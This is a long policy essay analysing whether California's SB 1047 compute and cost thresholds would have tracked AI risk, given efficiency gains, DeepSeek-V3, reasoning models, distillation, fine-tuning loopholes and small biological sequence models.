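Loss on old text datasets doesn't directly measure what a legislature cares about. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results instead. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The efficiency gains they found were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Their method treats capability as a single number, which they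 acknowledge is a simplification. It is a bigger simplification for critical harm, which depends on a few particular abilities.

Estimates are much higher when they count only models that catch up with a level of capability others have already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took this approach with models from 2023 to 2025. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the post drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and about 60 in a weighted average. The post's forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

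These figures include improvements after pre-training, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the estimate of 3. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found it plausible, though perhaps slightly high, that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls 16 to 26 times a year, but thought this range overstated algorithmic progress.

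*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, explains why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. Including their error bars, they range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Developers often don't disclose training compute, so each trend line rests on a handful of guesses, and some have produced absurd results such as 30,000 times a year. Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. The more elaborate statistical models assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to one critic, correcting this assumption could show that progress is up to nine times slower than one published estimate.

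The essay's author still estimates that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when all kinds of training are counted, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, but calls the evidence shoddy, which seems fair. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a steady tenfold annual gain would amount to about a millionfold improvement between them, and the author finds it hard to see where that much improvement came from. Better data probably explains some of it.

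Another explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that all the improvements since an older type of language model made training only about 8 times more efficient at the level of performance modern models reach with 10^15 operations. At the compute levels of 2023, the estimated gain was far larger. The switch to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, accounted for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between parameters and data accounted for most of the rest. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the large-scale figures are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. If the finding holds, efficiency improves in occasional jumps, and a legislature that lowered its threshold by the same percentage every year would often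 set it too high or too low.

The effect on SB 1047 is easier to see in numbers. Suppose that a developer in 2024 needed exactly 10^26 operations to reach some level of capability:

compute needed later = 10^26 ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^years

The table applies this to several rates, assuming as before that computing costs $1.39 per 10^18 operations. The rate of 6 is between the older estimate of 3 and Epoch AI's guess of 10.

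| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Share of the threshold | Cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1/9 | $15 million |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1/36 | $3.9 million |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1/100 | $1.4 million |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1/256 | $0.5 million |

At 60 times a year, the cost would be about $39,000, which is hard to believe for a model that capable. The choice among the more cautious rates makes little difference to whether the law would apply. Even at 3 times a year, an equally capable model in 2026 would be so far below both thresholds that its developer would have no reason to consider them. The equal-performance clause in the spring drafts would have covered that model.

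### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied a concrete case three months after the veto. DeepSeek (2024) described the training of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, in unusual detail. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The approximation introduced earlier gives:

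6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold and a third of the EU's. Hooker had complained that no law specified how to count operations for this type of model, and recommended including all the experts. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, still below California's threshold but well above the EU's. The lower figure fits SB 1047 better, because the bill counted the operations used in training, and chips perform very few operations for inactive parameters.

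DeepSeek's famous cost figure for DeepSeek-V3, $5.576 million, is the company's reported 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The figure covers the final training run, including a small amount for fine-tuning, but excludes researchers' salaries and earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. Building a company that can produce DeepSeek-V3 costs much more.

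Most of these omissions matter less for SB 1047, because the bill also counted only the market price of computing. Even if the relevant cost were ten times higher, it would be only $56 million.

DeepSeek's own figures suggest that it spent little because the run needed few operations, not because it had found a way to make computing cheap, as people sometimes assumed. The run cost about $1.70 per 10^18 operations, slightly more than the $1.39 assumed earlier, even though DeepSeek trained partly with 8-bit numbers. (The approximation leaves out some operations, so the true price was a little lower.) At $1.70, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost $170 million and met both of the bill's tests.

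DeepSeek also trained V3 on only 2,048 H800 chips, in just under two months. At the speeds assumed earlier for the H100, these could perform at most about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, well below the 10^20 at which SB 1047's rules for computing clusters began. A cloud company in California could have rented out the whole cluster without having to ask what the customer wanted it for.

DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 beat other open-weight models and performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The model scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and did especially well in mathematics and competitive programming. It was behind GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions in English and slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks. These are the company's own results, and a developer has some freedom to choose flattering tests, but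 DeepSeek published the model's parameters, so others could check the results.

The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations. If so, DeepSeek matched them with about a third of their compute, which is impressive but in line with one year of progress at the older rate. SB 1047 would probably not have covered GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet either, so DeepSeek probably didn't match a covered model with a thirtieth of the compute.

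The results also don't show that DeepSeek-V3 was a dangerous model below the threshold, because tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming can't establish whether it could materially help someone cause mass casualties. Wiener had argued that, on the evidence at the time, models below 10^26 could not cause critical harm. If he was right about GPT-4o and Claude, then DeepSeek-V3, which has similar ability, probably couldn't either. The comparison is imperfect, though, because anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users.

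DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence that a company could join the leading group of 2024 with a few million dollars of computing, but much weaker evidence that the threshold had failed to cover a dangerous model. The worry is that once the leading models do have dangerous capabilities, another company could match them for a similarly small sum.

### Why new dangers may still appear in the largest models

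The best reply to the efficiency objection predates SB 1047. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a model's performance as the result of two conversions, from dollars to operations and from operations to performance, both of which improve over time. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

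Cheaper training helps small developers, who can now afford a level of performance that was once too expensive. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which large developers can use the same improvements to get more performance from their own budgets. By the time a small company matches last year's best result, the largest companies have usually surpassed it. The largest companies may even extend their lead, since they have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their best methods secret.

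If dangerous capabilities require high performance, they should appear first in the largest training runs. A law that covers only those runs would then apply to the first models with a new dangerous capability, and it wouldn't matter much that last year's capabilities had become cheap. This is a good argument for some compute threshold, but a weaker one for California's, at least at first, because the largest known runs of 2024 were still well below 10^26.

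Two further assumptions are open to doubt. The first is that the developer will notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues point out that some capabilities may become apparent only after many people have used a model. The second is that the largest developers will keep finding new capabilities. Their lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling, as it does in recognising handwritten digits, where computers have been almost perfect since the early 2000s. Some critical harms may work like this. Once a model can guide an amateur through every step of making a weapon, a more capable model adds little to the danger, and cheaper models need only reach the same level to be about as dangerous.

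The main limit of this reply is that the access effect continues after the first developer has found the danger, so the number of companies able to train an equally dangerous model keeps growing. Pilz and his co-authors acknowledge this and claim only that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", which they hope society will use to prepare. That is plausible in cybersecurity, because the owner of the most advanced model can find and repair flaws before others find them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a very good model may not easily find a cure for something created with the help of a somewhat weaker one.

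SB 1047 would have provided warning of a dangerous model but little protection afterwards. The developer of the first dangerous model would have had duties for that model and unmodified copies of it, but a company that trained an equivalent model two years later with a tenth of the compute would have had none.

How long this period lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves and how much compute the followers have. Suppose a danger had appeared in 2024 in a model trained with 10^26 operations. A developer limited to DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations could have matched that model after about three years if efficiency tripled each year, just under two years if it grew sixfold each year, and about eighteen months if it grew tenfold. Developers with more compute would have matched it sooner.

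DeepSeek-V3 caught up faster than that, because the leading models it matched had not used 10^26 operations. Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and DeepSeek published its report in December. On the company's own benchmarks, an open-weight model had therefore caught up within about six months. One case can't establish a typical delay, and an equal average over several benchmarks can hide a large gap in a rare skill. The gaps among the leading models were also small. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the best model improved by about 0.55 units a year. The gap between the first and the tenth was therefore a little over four months of progress, although several of the ten came from the same few large companies.

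### How both thresholds would have moved

Falling prices would have added to the effect of better training methods. According to Pilz and colleagues, the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If cloud prices had followed the same trend from $1.39 per 10^18 operations in 2024, they would have reached the break-even price of $1 after about a year. From then on, the cost threshold would have determined which models the law covered.

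The table combines these prices with a threefold efficiency gain each year. It also shows how large the biggest training runs would be if they started at 10^25 operations and grew fourfold each year, which Heim and Koessler report as the trend since 2010.

| Year | Price per 10^18 operations | Smallest run meeting both tests | Compute that would have given the same capability in 2024 | Largest run on the past trend |
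|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.39 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 2026 | $0.69 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $0.35 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

These projections use round numbers and ignore the inflation adjustment, which would have raised the $100 million threshold by a few per cent a year. Rental prices can also rise, because they depend on demand as well as on chips. But over four years, the table shows cheaper computing raising the size of the smallest covered run by a factor of 2.9, while better methods make each operation 81 times as productive. Most of the loss of coverage comes from efficiency, so removing the cost threshold would have solved only a small part of the problem.

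The last column supports Pilz and his co-authors. On these assumptions, the largest models would have passed both thresholds by 2026 and far exceeded them by 2028. The law would therefore have covered the developers most likely to discover new dangers. But the level of capability a model could reach without being covered would have risen by a factor of more than 200, measured by the compute needed to reach it in 2024.

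The number of covered models would have grown at the same time. In its median forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed 10^25. It also projected that the yearly increase would grow. By the end of 2028, many of the 81 would be well behind the best models. The cost threshold would have excluded some of them, since a run of 10^26 operations would cost only $35 million at the 2028 price in the table.

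So it isn't obvious whether a legislature should raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler say that better efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, because a dangerous model then takes less compute to train. They also say that a regulator should raise it if models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if so many small developers cross it that oversight becomes too expensive. Reasons to lower it and to raise it could arise in the same year. Lowering the threshold would then cover cheaply trained imitators of a dangerous model along with many harmless models, while raising it would exempt both.

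The same problem affects later laws that use a fixed number. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary on the state's 2025 law SB 53, which also uses 10^26, warns that such a threshold will miss efficient new models while still flagging old, inefficient ones. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or grows about 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than nearly all the estimates above. Even at that rate, a capability that required 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only about 3.5 × 10^25 two years later. Hooker preferred a threshold that adjusts itself each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that falling compute requirements remain the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation.

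## Capability added after the main training run: reasoning models and distillation

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, two weeks after the legislature passed SB 1047 and while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. The model was an early version of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It did much better than GPT-4o in mathematics and science, apparently without a larger pre-training run. A threshold based on training compute can miss improvements like this.

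### How o1 improved

After pre-training, a reasoning model goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In the usual method, the developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, has it write several attempts and scores them. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, and repeats this with new problems. OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, but its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes a model that learned to correct its mistakes and break difficult steps into simpler ones.

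The other source of improvement is inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much computation as one with 100. A user can also have the model attempt the same question many times.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o and o1 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. o1's parameters were the same in all three cases, so the rise from 74% to 93% came entirely from inference compute.

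Extra attempts helped much less with science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard biology, chemistry and physics questions, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and its biology score fell slightly. GPT-4o scored 50.6% with one attempt, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had still made a large difference.

Repeated attempts are most useful to someone who can tell which one worked. In a simulated programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, which was above the gold medal threshold. A hacker may also find out quickly whether an attack works, but a person making a biological weapon would usually need slow and dangerous experiments to find out. Inference compute therefore probably adds more to the risk of cyberattacks than to that of biological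 weapons.

### Which of this computation the bill counted

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so it is training in the ordinary sense. But the California Legislature defined a covered model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, without listing which stages of training counted. If a developer spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model would exceed the threshold only if reinforcement learning counted.

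The fine-tuning clause would not have settled whether reinforcement learning counted as "initial training", because the bill defined fine-tuning only for models that were already covered. A developer could have argued that initial training ended with pre-training. The state could have replied that it continued until the reinforcement learning was done. The state's reading seems better, but a clause like the one in SB 53, which adds together the compute from these stages, would have prevented the argument.

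The answer would not have affected o1-preview. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4o, and that reasoning training added 1% to 30% to the compute of the original model. It presumed that the original model was GPT-4o or its smaller version. Combining the two high estimates gives 6.5 × 10^25, which is below the bill's threshold of 10^26. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

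Inference compute is used after training, and each user can choose a different amount, so no training threshold can include it, however the legislature words it. SB 1047's testing rules did address some later improvements by requiring the developer of a covered model to assess the risks of giving it tools or combining it with other software. But those rules applied only to models that exceeded the thresholds.

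### Replacing training with inference

In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley published an experiment on how far inference compute can replace training compute. They gave competition mathematics problems to a small language model, which could revise its answers or search through many solutions while another model scored the steps. They compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered directly. *o1* (2024), a page on LifeArchitect.ai, links this work to OpenAI's model.

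Both models had the same total compute budget, so the small one could use for inference the compute its developer had saved on training. On problems it could already solve some of the time, the small model beat the larger one. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped little, and more pre-training was the better use of compute.

The size of the inference budget depends on how much people use the model. Let M be how many times larger the big model is, D the number of training tokens for each model, and T the number of tokens the big model writes over its lifetime. At six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token written, the totals match when:

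small model's tokens per answer ÷ big model's = M + 3 × (M − 1) × D ÷ T

With M = 14, the small model can write about 18 times as many tokens per answer if the big model writes ten times as many tokens as it trained on. If the big model writes only a tenth as many as it trained on, the small model can write about 400 times as many per answer. A popular chatbot is closer to the first case. A small group that uses a model for one harmful project asks few questions, so it can use a lot of computation on each one.

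*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might require only 10^24 in one that uses repeated sampling or longer reasoning. At the price assumed earlier, the smaller training run would cost about $1.4 million. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the Google DeepMind experiment suggests that extra computation at inference cannot make up for less training when the smaller model has almost no chance of success. The paper also finds no duties attached to inference in the EU's AI Act, the rescinded federal order or Britain's emerging rules.

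### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, is the clearest case of a newer model doing better with less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, though it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

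Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

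OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning on a model that large requires slow, expensive experiments and time to prepare the data. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because it was short of time. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

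The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Even for GPT-4.5, estimates fall on both sides of SB 1047's threshold. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on scaling, estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. The estimate in the last row below comes from multiplying Epoch AI's ranges for the number of H100 chips and the length of the run, assuming 40% utilisation.

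| Basis for the GPT-4.5 estimate | Training operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list of large models, marked low-precision | 6.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Epoch AI's range of 40,000–100,000 chips for 90–165 days | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Yes |

The last row implies a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion at Epoch AI's range of prices, so GPT-4.5 probably met both of the bill's tests. If GPT-5 used a tenth as much compute, it was below 10^26 on all of these estimates. But a long period of reinforcement learning could have raised its total considerably, so nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether it crossed the threshold.

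If GPT-5 was below the threshold, SB 1047 would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. If both were above it, the law would have covered both. A threshold can work even when compute ranks models in the wrong order, provided the dangerous ones are all above it. That is difficult to ensure when the leading models used similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, while some larger models were no better than their competitors.

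Reasoning methods were likely to reduce training compute by less over time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute equals pre-training after eight months, and increasing it further requires much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Once post-training equals pre-training, a law that counted only pre-training would leave out half of the training compute.

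### Distillation and the teacher's compute

A developer can also make a small model more capable by distilling a larger one into it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, along with six smaller models distilled from it. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples it had produced with the help of R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

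DeepSeek reported that the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. The distilled model's score was close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for a single attempt by o1. It trailed R1 by more on GPQA Diamond, with 62.1% against 71.5%, so distillation may transfer a method of solving problems better than knowledge.

The extra training was very cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the calculation is:

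6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 operations

That costs about $2,100 at the price assumed earlier. The token count is a guess, but ten times as much computation would still cost only about $21,000. Neither figure includes the cost of training R1 or producing the examples.

The original Qwen model took far more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that training the 72-billion-parameter version took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 for the 32-billion version if Alibaba used the same amount of text. Adding the 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 gives a total of 6.8 × 10^24. SB 1047 would not have covered the student model even if it had counted the pre-training of both models.

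The counting rule would matter for a student model whose teacher is a covered model. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and a student with 5 × 10^24. The teacher has 500 billion active parameters and generates the same four billion tokens of examples.

| Operations counted for the student | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and the writing of the examples | 5.004 × 10^24 | No |
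| Its own training, the examples and the teacher's training | 2.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

Counting the compute used to produce synthetic data, as the EU does, therefore makes almost no difference. The student would exceed the threshold only if the teacher's own training compute were also counted. Under SB 1047, that compute almost certainly would not have counted, because the bill's definitions did not mention distillation and "trained using" a quantity of computing power most naturally refers to the power used to train the model itself.

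Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, raises the same problem for SB 53 and suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute toward the distilled model's total. Otherwise, a company could train a large model and release a distilled one that has similar capabilities but falls outside the law. But counting the teacher's compute could needlessly cover a small model distilled only to translate menus. A company that trains on another company's outputs also may not know how much compute the teacher used.

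A distilled student model would not have been a covered model derivative either, because it has its own parameters and all four kinds of derivative in SB 1047 were copies of a covered model. The bill required developers' safety protocols to address whether someone could use a covered model to create "another covered model" that might enable a critical harm, but a small student would not have counted as a covered model.

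The bill might still have reached a company that distilled its own covered model. It would have barred the company from putting that model to commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "materially enable" a critical harm. The Attorney General could have argued that a model met this test if its abilities were distilled into a dangerous second model. That argument would not have worked against a company that distilled someone else's model, because that company had not developed the original.

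### The $10 million gap for fine-tuned copies

The legislature seems to have intended fine-tuning a covered model directly to be harder to exempt. But the final wording leaves a gap, because both of its clauses on fine-tuned copies apply only if the fine-tuning costs more than $10 million.

| Compute used to fine-tune a covered model | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
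| Less than 3 × 10^25 | Derivative | Neither |
| Exactly 3 × 10^25 | Covered model and derivative | Neither |
| More than 3 × 10^25 | New covered model | Neither |

The overlap in the middle row is harmless, but the last column matters. At the earlier price, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train V3. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning costs less than $10 million. Read literally, the bill counted an exact copy of a covered model as a derivative but did not count a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $2,000 to make it more dangerous.

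This looks like a drafting mistake. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, treated a model fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model regardless of cost. Adding the $10 million condition to that rule protected small developers from taking on a large developer's duties, but adding it to the definition of a derivative removed cheaply fine-tuned copies from the original developer's responsibilities.

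Commentators on the bill described the clauses differently from the official text. Inside Global Tech wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, although the text made that figure a maximum. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tuned models had to reach 3 × 10^25 operations "to become non-derivative", which implies that models fine-tuned with less compute remained derivatives. The legislature probably intended this, although the bill's wording was different.

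Other provisions would have partly covered such models. A copy "combined with other software" also counted as a derivative, so a company that built its fine-tuned model into an app might have brought it back under the law. The original developer had to protect its model against unsafe modifications and test for the risks they created. If a cheaply modified copy caused a disaster, the state could have argued that the original covered model had materially enabled it. But the shutdown duty applied only to covered models and their derivatives, so a developer could have claimed that its own cheaply fine-tuned versions were exempt.

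### Ball's case against compute thresholds

Dean Ball, a critic of regulating AI models directly, argued in the week after o1-preview's release that the model had undermined the basis of laws like SB 1047. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien* that such laws assumed developers could greatly improve models only by making them larger, and that training compute determined a model's capabilities. He thought o1 had disproved the first assumption and complicated the second.

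Ball's best example was o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that outperformed GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics exam. Epoch AI later judged that OpenAI had probably trained it with fewer than 10^25 operations. Ball suggested that a future model of this kind could have dangerous coding abilities while staying below every proposed threshold. The reasoning methods had also affected OpenAI's assessment of danger. Ball reported that the company now rated the biological weapons risk of its models as "moderate", meaning they might give an expert some meaningful help.

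Ball did not think a law could solve the problem by counting inference compute. He argued that a government would have to monitor how people used models, or make companies do it, which would invade privacy and push some users towards systems beyond the government's reach. He preferred to regulate what people do with AI. Ansari was more optimistic about monitoring inference and found that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms already had a technical basis in commercial products. But none of them was adequate against a capable state running its own models.

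Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which Ball wrote after the veto, added the objection that developers were learning to train one model across several data centres. If each site carried out only part of a run, no cloud company would see enough computation to identify its customer as a possible developer of a covered model. Ball acknowledged that such training was technically difficult, because the sites have to exchange enormous numbers of parameter updates. He did not know whether it would work across different companies' data centres or different kinds of chips.

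SB 1047 counted the operations used in training wherever they took place, so splitting the run could have made the bill harder to enforce but would not have changed whether it covered the model. The bill's rules for cloud companies were weak even when training was not split. At the speed assumed earlier and 40% utilisation, a cluster of 50,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Such a cluster is half the size at which the rules began to apply, so its operator would not have had to ask the customer any questions.

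OpenAI had probably used a form of decentralised training before Ball wrote this. *GPT 4.5*, a technical reference page, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than a single cluster could provide. Epoch AI estimates that the training run lasted from about May to September 2024. The run fits Ball's point that large AI companies wanted to pool their data centres. OpenAI's purpose was to get enough chips, so the run is not evidence of evasion.

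### Do reasoning models still need large base models?

Reinforcement learning needs a pre-trained base model to start from. If only large base models produce the best reasoning models, a threshold will still select the developers most likely to create new dangers. Ball partly agreed, since he expected large training runs to continue and OpenAI to apply its reasoning methods to larger models. But he also thought others would copy the methods within months, and DeepSeek-R1 appeared about four months later.

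There is good evidence that larger base models still help. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. Meta released the models within eight months of each other, so differences in training methods should have had little effect. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as this trend predicted. Smaller reasoning models still beat it because their developers had found a more efficient way to improve performance.

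The reasoning models of 2025 fit this account only if "large" can include base models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on base models at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. These were large for their time but well below California's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on a model trained with less than a tenth of GPT-4o's compute. Developers needed a good base model, but it did not have to be one that SB 1047 would have covered.

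GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to judge. *GPT 6*, a LifeArchitect.ai page, estimates that the model's pre-training lasted from about January to July, with reinforcement learning still under way in August. If so, OpenAI again made a long pre-training run before adding reasoning. These dates are consistent with Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but they can't confirm it, because the dates themselves are unconfirmed and don't show how many chips OpenAI used.

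Even if the newest abilities appear first in very large models, smaller models soon gain them. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI concluded that frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available within a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. Distillation makes this easier, because a smaller developer can train its own model on a leading model's answers without repeating that model's training.

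## Small specialised models: the case of biology

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom gave no example, and the phrase could describe several kinds of model. He may have meant a small general model, such as a cheap chatbot that matches an older and larger one, which raises the efficiency problem that DeepSeek-V3 illustrates. He may also have meant a small model fine-tuned for one harmful purpose, such as writing malicious software. The word "specialized" best fits a third reading, a scientific model that does one kind of technical work and little else.

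Biological models are a good test of whether SB 1047's thresholds tracked risk, because the bill listed biological weapons among its critical harms and these models use far less compute than leading chatbots. They provide little evidence about the danger of cheap chatbots.

### What biological sequence models do

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as letters, and a protein is a chain of 20 kinds of amino acid. Because these chains can be written as text, researchers can train a language model on them.

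The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and the chip company Nvidia led the development of Evo 2, a DNA model. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It learned by predicting the next letter, much as a chatbot learns by predicting the next word.

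The trained model can estimate how probable a sequence is. If a mutation makes a sequence much less probable, the mutation is likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations. Brixi and colleagues used these estimates to help identify dangerous variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Evo 2 can also write new DNA. When it wrote sequences as long as a small bacterial genome, nearly 70% of the genes resembled known ones, compared with 18% for the first Evo model.

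ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, proposes the rest of a protein when a scientist specifies part of its sequence, structure or function. According to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, it can produce working proteins that are very different from any known protein. Neither model can chat with a beginner or talk someone through an experiment.

### How far below the thresholds they are

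The approximation for the training compute of chatbots also works for Evo 2, which has 40.3 billion parameters:

6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 operations

That is about two-thirds of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports more than 10^24 operations for its largest model, which the company believed was the most compute anyone had used for a biological model. The formula gives less than half that figure for a single pass through the reported 771 billion tokens of training data, so the model probably saw much of its data more than once.

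Executive Order 14110 had a lower compute threshold for biology models. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^23 operations using "primarily biological sequence data". The first model known to exceed it was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts its training compute at six times the threshold.

Many useful tools are much smaller. RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes, took four weeks to train on eight chips. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) estimates the cost at about $10,000 and argues that compute is an impractical basis for controlling misuse when tools are this cheap.

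| Model | Training operations | Relative to the order's 10^23 | Relative to SB 1047's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | 3.7 × 10^20 | 1/270 | 1/270,000 |
| Evo 1 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1/8 | 1/7,900 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | about 9.4 × 10^22 | just below | 1/1,100 |
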